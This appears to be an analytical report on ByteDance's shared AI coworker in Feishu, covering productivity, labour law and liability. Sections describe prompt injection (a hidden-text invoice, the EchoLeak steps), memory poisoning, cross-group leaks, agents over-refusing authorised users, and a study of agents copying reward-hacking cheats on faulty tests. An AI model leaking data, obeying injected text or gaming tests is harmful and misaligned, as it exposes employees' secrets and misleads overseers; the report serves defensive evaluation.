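A calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a release needs 100 hours, of which 36 are coding and 64 are everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for decisions. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release now takes 77 hours, and the team can finish 100 ÷ 77 ≈ 1.3 times as many releases in the same time. A large gain on about a third of the work therefore has only a moderate effect on the whole. The 36 hours are chosen to fit the result, and there are other possible explanations, such as developers putting more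 into each release or writing programs they never meant to publish.

A 30 per cent increase in releases is a good result for a software tool. The lack of extra downloads is more worrying, because a release that nobody wants is of little use. However, users may take longer than developers to respond.

ByteDance could fairly cite this research on programmers to support its argument about handovers. It is quite good evidence that the other 64 hours are the problem, and if they are, it makes sense to build an agent for them. But the research doesn't show that an agent would solve the problem, because those hours include different kinds of delay. An agent can shorten the time a document waits because nobody told the reviewer it was ready. It can do much less when the reviewer knows but has 40 other documents to read, and that backlog will soon grow if every team's agent produces documents faster.

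A company that tries an AI coworker should look at the reviewers' queue as well as the agent's output. If drafts arrive faster but approvals do not, the agent has mostly shifted the delay from drafting to a manager's review.

### How quickly agents have improved at whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on complete jobs, which avoids the problem of measuring a single step. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including product animations, building designs and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

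In October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, the new best score, and gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

How much time an agent saves an employer depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and a person needs one hour to tell whether the agent's version is good enough. If it isn't, the professional does the whole job. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project takes 1 + 0.975 × 10 = 10.75 hours of human time, which is longer than without the agent. At 41.3%, it takes 1 + 0.587 × 10 = 6.87 hours, almost a third less than without the agent.

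In this model, an agent saves time when its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the working time, which is 10% here. The best agents passed 10% during the past year, which is a strong reason not to use experiments from 2025 to judge what agents can do for a company now. The model also implies that a 59% failure rate can be acceptable where checking is quick, while a much lower rate can be too high where checking takes nearly as long as the job.

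A company can't assume the 41.3% holds for Doubao Work, which does not offer Claude. The index also doesn't test teamwork, because it excludes projects that require working in a team or talking to the client during the job. The agent works from one fixed brief and delivers one result. It never has to deal with a colleague changing the deadline in another chat, or send anyone a reminder.

A shared agent could therefore do poorly on the projects in the index and still be useful at Heng'an, where each task is small and the hard part is knowing whom to ask. An agent that can produce a professional animation from a clear brief may also be a nuisance in a group of seven people who disagree about what the animation is for.

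### Staffing

If an agent reduces the work people have to do, a company may need fewer employees. Neither 钛媒体 nor Zhang reports any customer's staff numbers before and after it adopted an agent, so it is unknown whether any of these companies has cut a job because of its agent.

Adopt A Cow's calculation took at most half a working day if one person did it, and that person presumably had other duties, so it would be difficult to abolish the post because of this saving. Heng'an's 42 hours a day, if they really were working time, correspond to about five full-time jobs, but they may be spread in small pieces over staff at 13 warehouses and dozens of service providers. The company might also have used the time to answer enquiries that nobody had got round to before.

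钛媒体 doesn't expect AI to replace companies' employees in the short term. It says people will still have to handle complex decisions, responsibility, customer relationships and coordination between departments. The last item is odd, because the same article says the AI coworker is meant to reduce the work of coordination. Perhaps both are true because the agent passes on questions and answers while people settle disagreements. If so, employees who mainly pass on information have more reason to worry than those who settle disagreements.

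Chinese labour law makes it fairly risky for an employer to dismiss that employee just because an agent has taken over the work. In December 2025 Beijing's human resources and social security bureau published the case of Liu, who collected map data by hand for a technology company. The company switched to automated collection with AI, closed Liu's department and ended the contract. It cited a "major change in objective circumstances", which is a ground for dismissal with notice under Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law.

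The arbitrators ruled that the dismissal was illegal. The legal ground for the dismissal is meant for events outside an employer's control, such as a forced relocation, but this company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risk of that choice on to its employee. The arbitrators expected an employer in this position to negotiate a change to the contract first, or offer training or another suitable post.

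The reasoning would apply naturally to an AI coworker, because a company chooses to switch one on and Feishu's approval process records that decision. An employee lawfully dismissed on this ground usually receives one month's pay for each year of service, while compensation for an illegal dismissal is twice that. Someone with ten years at a company and a salary of 10,000 yuan a month would receive 100,000 yuan in the first case and 200,000 in the second.

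The case does not ban replacing people with AI. Published arbitration cases in China guide later decisions but don't bind them. Article 41 of the same law also permits layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce after a "major technological innovation", if the employer still has too many staff after changing their contracts. The employer has to consult the staff or their union and report its plan to the labour authorities.

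An employer can also reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. A returns department that normally loses two of its ten employees a year could shrink to eight in that time without any case going to arbitration. If AI coworkers reduce employment at ByteDance's customers, the first sign will probably be fewer job advertisements, which a before-and-after figure for one task would not show.

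## How shared agents can leak information or act wrongly

The customers' before-and-after figures also leave out the harm an agent does when it goes wrong. A shared agent is useful partly because it belongs to many groups and can pass news between them, but this also means it can reveal one group's secrets to another.

### A question that crosses two groups

Suppose a company adds one agent to both a pay-review group and a project group. The pay-review group has refused a raise to one of the project's two testers, who will therefore leave in January. A developer who belongs only to the project group asks the agent there whether the project will still have two testers next year. The head of development, who belongs to both groups, might ask the same question. The agent's answer depends on whose permissions the system checks.

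| Permissions checked | The developer asks | The head of development asks in the project group | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's only | The agent can answer and may add the reason | The agent can answer, and the whole group sees it | None |
| The asker's only | No answer | The agent can answer, and the whole group sees it | Scheduled tasks have no asker whose permissions the system could check |
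| Both | No answer | The agent can answer, and the whole group sees it | The agent can use only what it and the asker may both open |
| Those of everyone who will see the reply | No answer | No answer in the group | The member with the least access sets the limit for all |

Only the last rule reliably keeps the pay review secret, and it is crude. The developer has good reason to know that there will be one tester from January, but no reason to know about the refused raise. Permissions apply to a whole chat, so they can't share part of a sentence and withhold the rest. To share only the news about the tester, the company has to let the agent read about the raise and rely on the language model to leave it out.

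ByteDance's agent seems to follow the first rule unless a company restricts it. The Chinese technology site 极客公园 (2026) tried the agent in its own newsroom and reports in *豆包工作 AI 同事发布* that users can get the latest news even from groups they don't belong to, as long as the agent is a member. The site presents this as an advantage, which it is for two teams working on the same event. The company should mark the pay-review group as private in Feishu, though the developer would then learn nothing from the agent, not even the harmless half of the answer.

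### How well language models keep secrets

If nobody has marked the group as private, the model has to judge what it may tell each person. Developers mostly train models on conversations with a single user, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that such a model has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual chat format has only one "user" role. Messages from seven colleagues therefore reach the model as one text with seven names in it.

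*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents withhold information they shouldn't share, using 265 invented workplace scenarios. In one type, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. When a single agent had all the facts and a strong instruction to protect privacy, it still passed on 36.8% of the facts it should have left out, on average across eight models. The rate ranged from 19.3% for GPT-6 Astra to 49.5% for Kimi K2.5.

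These percentages are somewhat harsh because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared even once. They also examined the agent's summary of the relevant facts, which comes before its final answer. But the pattern is worrying for an office. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. The reason for the tester's departure is that kind of detail.

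A model can also be too cautious. Yang and colleagues had 26 models guard resources such as a salary database. Some users made legitimate requests, and others falsely claimed to have authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM 5.3, one of the outside models in Doubao Work, scored 98.1 and 92.9, so the trade-off is milder for some models. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from an initial 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth round of conversation, and a group chat at work can go on for months.

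Some companies divide the data between agents so that they don't have to rely on the model's judgement. The fashion brand TEENIE WEENIE uses two AI coworkers for 77 shops, according to 极客公园. One analyses the company's database and writes recommendations for each shop. The other talks to the shop managers and receives only those recommendations, so a manager can't get it to reveal the rest of the database.

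This is a sensible design, but Gupta and colleagues found that it reduced useful information as well as leaks. When each user had a separate agent with only that user's data, the share of inappropriate facts passed on fell from 36.8% to 19.0%, but the agents collected only about 57% of the facts they needed, compared with 96% for the single agent. Somebody can also combine harmless answers from several agents to work out information that none of them revealed. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports that prompting the models to reason step by step blocked only 31–39% of such reconstructions in one experiment.

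### Secrets, errors and false instructions in memory

Even if an agent answers the developer correctly, it can leak the pay review days later through its saved notes. While reading the pay-review chat, it may save a note that the tester is leaving because of the refused raise. When somebody in the project group later asks for a staffing plan, the software searches for relevant notes and gives this one to the model. The original chat's permissions protect the information only if the software has stored them with the note.

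Errors spread in the same way. If an employee tells the agent that a supplier delivers in three days when it takes five, every later order may arrive late, including those for colleagues who never saw the conversation. A false instruction is worse because it can change what the agent treats as allowed. If somebody falsely writes in the project group that the HR director has agreed to share pay decisions there, the agent may save this as a fact and treat it as permission weeks later. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

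Separate stores help only if the software enforces the separation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test that ran 164 searches of a shared memory for entries that should have been off limits. The search tool, which finds entries by meaning, returned them in 43.9% of cases. It also missed 14.3% of the entries it should have found.

Gupta and colleagues found that giving agents a mixture of private and shared memory helped them collect 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, but also exposed more restricted information. The share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user, through messages or memory, rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the researchers had told the agents to protect privacy. The agents leaked less in their messages to one another, so a company that checked only the messages would have missed the overall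 increase.

To separate memories properly, the software would have to save each note with its source and a list of the people who may read it, and check both before giving the note to the model. It would also have to update the list whenever somebody leaves a group. Deleting a note has to include removing its information from everywhere else the agent used it. The agent may have used a wrong delivery time in a skill, a table and a scheduled task, and deleting only the note would leave the error in all three.

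Staff can correct the delivery time in the agent's notes once someone notices the error, but 爱范儿's December test doesn't mention a way to find everything the agent has made from a memory. 上观新闻 describes the agent turning proven methods into memories and skills for the whole organisation, so a bad memory could spread widely before anyone corrects it.

### Prompt injection

A false instruction can also come from outside the company. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a message, file or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text. The model can usually tell them apart, but it sometimes mistakes a line in a stranger's invoice, such as "send us your price list", for an instruction from the company.

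The danger is greatest when an agent can read private information, read text from strangers and send messages. ByteDance's AI coworker can do all three if the company using it allows this. An attacker could email an invoice with a line in white text on a white background, asking the recipient to confirm last quarter's prices by reply. An employee would not see the line, but the agent would read it, and if it obeyed, it would email the prices to the attacker from its own address.

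A well-known flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, showed in 2025 that an attacker doesn't even need an agent that can send email. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that the attack could work as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter doesn't recognise them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email as background.
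3. Following the instructions, Copilot puts confidential information from the employee's files into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically and so sends the information to the attacker's server.

The employee never had to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it in June 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers. The EchoLeak demonstration still shows that an agent without a "send" button may have other ways to send data out.

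Newer tests suggest the general problem is far from solved. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agent systems in simulated groups with shared files, tools and memory. Its 208 scenarios used four kinds of attack in equal numbers: pressure from a user, instructions hidden in documents, false memories, and a series of harmless-looking steps that together leak information. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Feishu also supports, was one of the systems tested. It disclosed protected information in 29.3% of the scenarios with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 47.1% with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

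With either model, OpenClaw completed about 96% of the legitimate tasks, so a customer judging it only by its work would have been very satisfied. The leak rates combine all four attacks and apply only when somebody is attacking, so they don't predict how often an ordinary office would have a leak. Chen and colleagues also identified recurring causes that have little to do with clever attackers. For example, an agent may keep using a permission after the company has withdrawn it, or continue an old workflow after the group's membership has changed.

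Defences reduce leaks but make agents considerably less useful. Gupta and colleagues tested two filters that check or clean information before the agent uses it. Both cut the rate of inappropriate sharing to about 6%, but left the agent with only 75–78% of the facts it needed. In AgentLeak, another 2026 test, removing all sensitive data reduced task success by 30 to 65 percentage points, according to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. Checking only the agents' final output missed the 41.7% of violations that occurred in internal messages and memory.

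Enforcing the limits in ordinary software outside the model is more dependable, because a persuasive email can't change them. A company could let one agent read outside email but not see internal prices, and let another use the prices but not write to outsiders. The first agent may still be fooled by the invoice, but it has no internal prices to send.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Even without an attacker, cheating can spread among a company's agents if they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this spread in 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent.

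Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its program was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told the agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

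Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. The record still showed them a method that passed the test. A warning in the team chat worked well if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

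Agents sometimes carried the habit over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). This is mildly reassuring for products with written memories, although notes that recommended the cheat as a proven method might well have a stronger effect.

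Vaid did not test Doubao Work or any Doubao model, so there is no evidence that ByteDance's agents behave this way. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

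But office work has faulty tests too. For example, a purchasing system might reject any order without a batch number. An agent that doesn't have the number enters zeros, and the system accepts the order. Other agents that read the order table then have an example of how to get an order through. A company that uses four agents in its supply chain, as Adopt A Cow does, should therefore not let a system accept work merely because every field is filled in. Vaid recommends hidden checks before acceptance and a way for honest agents to have an acceptance reversed. Removing rejected work from the tables that other agents read would probably also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

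### ByteDance's safeguards against these failures

ByteDance has announced controls that at least partly address each of these failures. 极客公园 reports that key actions, such as changing a business system or joining a group outside the company, need human confirmation. It also reports that the system records everything the agent does, so a company can check it later.

| Failure | Most relevant safeguard | What it can do | What it leaves open |
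|---|---|---|---|
| Leak between groups | Private groups | Keep messages from a marked group out of other groups | Groups nobody has marked |
| Bad memory | Editable memories | Correct a note once somebody notices the error | Skills, tables and tasks based on the note |
| Prompt injection | Human confirmation of key actions | Stop an unauthorised change to a business system | Leaks by email or chat, if sending doesn't count as a key action |
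| Copied cheating | Record of actions | Help find the first cheat afterwards | Copies made before anyone looks |

Private groups are the safeguard that most closely matches one of these failures, provided that Feishu's software enforces them. If the setting only adds an instruction to the model's prompt, the results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that it will often fail. A company can test this by putting an invented fact in a private group and asking the agent for it elsewhere in several ways, then asking again a week later, when the fact may have entered the agent's memory.

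*生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper on generative AI security from ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, calls on companies to manage models, data, permissions and compliance audits in one system rather than as separate trials. Feishu's central console fits that advice quite well. But the white paper is older than the shared agent and is no substitute for test results. ByteDance could answer most of the open questions by publishing how often its agent leaks information or obeys hidden instructions in tests like those above.

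As of 5 December 2026, no leak or harmful action by a shared Doubao Work agent was publicly known. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the product had been open to all Feishu companies for only two days and the earlier trial was limited to selected ones. Leaks inside a company also rarely become public, since a developer who learns why a colleague is leaving, for example, may keep quiet about it.

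### Why human confirmation has limits

Much of this depends on a person stopping the agent before it does damage. That works well for a few important decisions a day and much less well for hundreds of small ones.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent sends a manager 240 requests a day, and 2% of them, about five, are wrong. Checking them all takes eight hours at two minutes each. At 15 seconds each it takes one hour, but the manager can do little more than read the agent's summary. If a careful check finds nine out of ten errors and a hurried one finds three out of ten, the hurried manager misses three or four errors a day instead of one every two days. Real managers would also face pressure to hurry, because a company that bought an agent to save time won't want a manager to spend all day supervising it.

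When 49 out of 50 requests are correct, the manager finds it harder to stay attentive, because approving without looking nearly always gives the right result. The manager also often knows only what the agent has written. If a hidden instruction has misled the agent about an invoice, the agent may describe the payment as routine.

At the carmaker Mengshi (猛士汽车), an AI coworker reviews suppliers' test data before a part goes into mass production, a step at which 极客公园 says there is no room for error. The system notifies an engineer about files that fail or score badly. This saves the engineers a lot of reading, but the most dangerous mistake is to pass a bad part with a good score. The article doesn't say whether anyone looks at the files that pass, and if no one does, such a part could go into production without a human check. Mengshi could have engineers check a random sample of these files,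 which would also show how often the agent is wrong.

Companies can make confirmation more effective by asking for it less often. If the manager above had to confirm only the riskiest 12 of the 240 requests, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders, careful checks would take 24 minutes a day. Fixed limits in the business system could handle many of the others, for instance by refusing any order above a certain amount. 钛媒体 argues that companies need an agent whose every step they can trace. A good record helps repair damage, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

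### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

An AI coworker has a manager and a place in the staff directory, but it can't be held liable because it is not a natural person, legal person or unincorporated organisation, the categories China's Civil Code recognises. Any loss it causes therefore falls on the customer, ByteDance or another party involved.

If an agent leaked a pay review, the customer would probably be held responsible first. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for it, and Article 51 requires it to set reasonable access permissions. If the organisation violates employees' rights and harms them, it must pay damages under Article 69 unless it can prove that it was not at fault. A company would find that hard to prove if it had added the agent to the pay-review group without marking the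 group as private.

ByteDance would normally be a contractor that processes the data on the customer's behalf. Article 21 requires the two to agree on the purpose, duration and method of the processing and on protective measures, and the customer must supervise the work. ByteDance may not use the data for other purposes or pass the work to another company without the customer's consent. In October, ByteDance switched on outside models such as Kimi and GLM by default for subscribers. If those models' developers process the data themselves, the customer must have consented.

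If an agent orders 6,000 bottles instead of 60 in the company's name, the supplier will probably expect payment. Article 147 of the Civil Code lets a party ask a court to cancel a transaction based on a serious misunderstanding, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat an agent's error as the company's misunderstanding. The manager who approved the order in a hurry is fairly well protected against claims by outsiders, because Article 1191 makes the employer liable for harm its staff cause to others in their work. The employer can recover the money from an employee only in cases of intent or gross negligence.

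Whether the company can recover its loss from ByteDance depends mainly on the service contract. 极客公园 asks who pays if the AI misreads a number, but answers by listing controls and advising that people keep final decisions and responsibility. None of the press accounts of the December opening quotes a liability clause, so a customer would need to check the contract for one before connecting an order system. If the contract excludes ByteDance's liability, Article 506 of the Civil Code still voids that exclusion for property losses caused by intent or gross negligence.

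China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They make providers responsible for the content their services generate and for users' personal data, but Article 2 exempts companies that use the technology without offering it to the public. An agent that compiles reports for colleagues would probably be exempt, while one that answers consumers might not be.

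Regulators could still impose stricter rules on agents. ByteDance released a phone with a Doubao agent that could operate other companies' apps. Industry contacts in Beijing later told a Lawfare writer that regulators were watching how people used it before deciding how to intervene.
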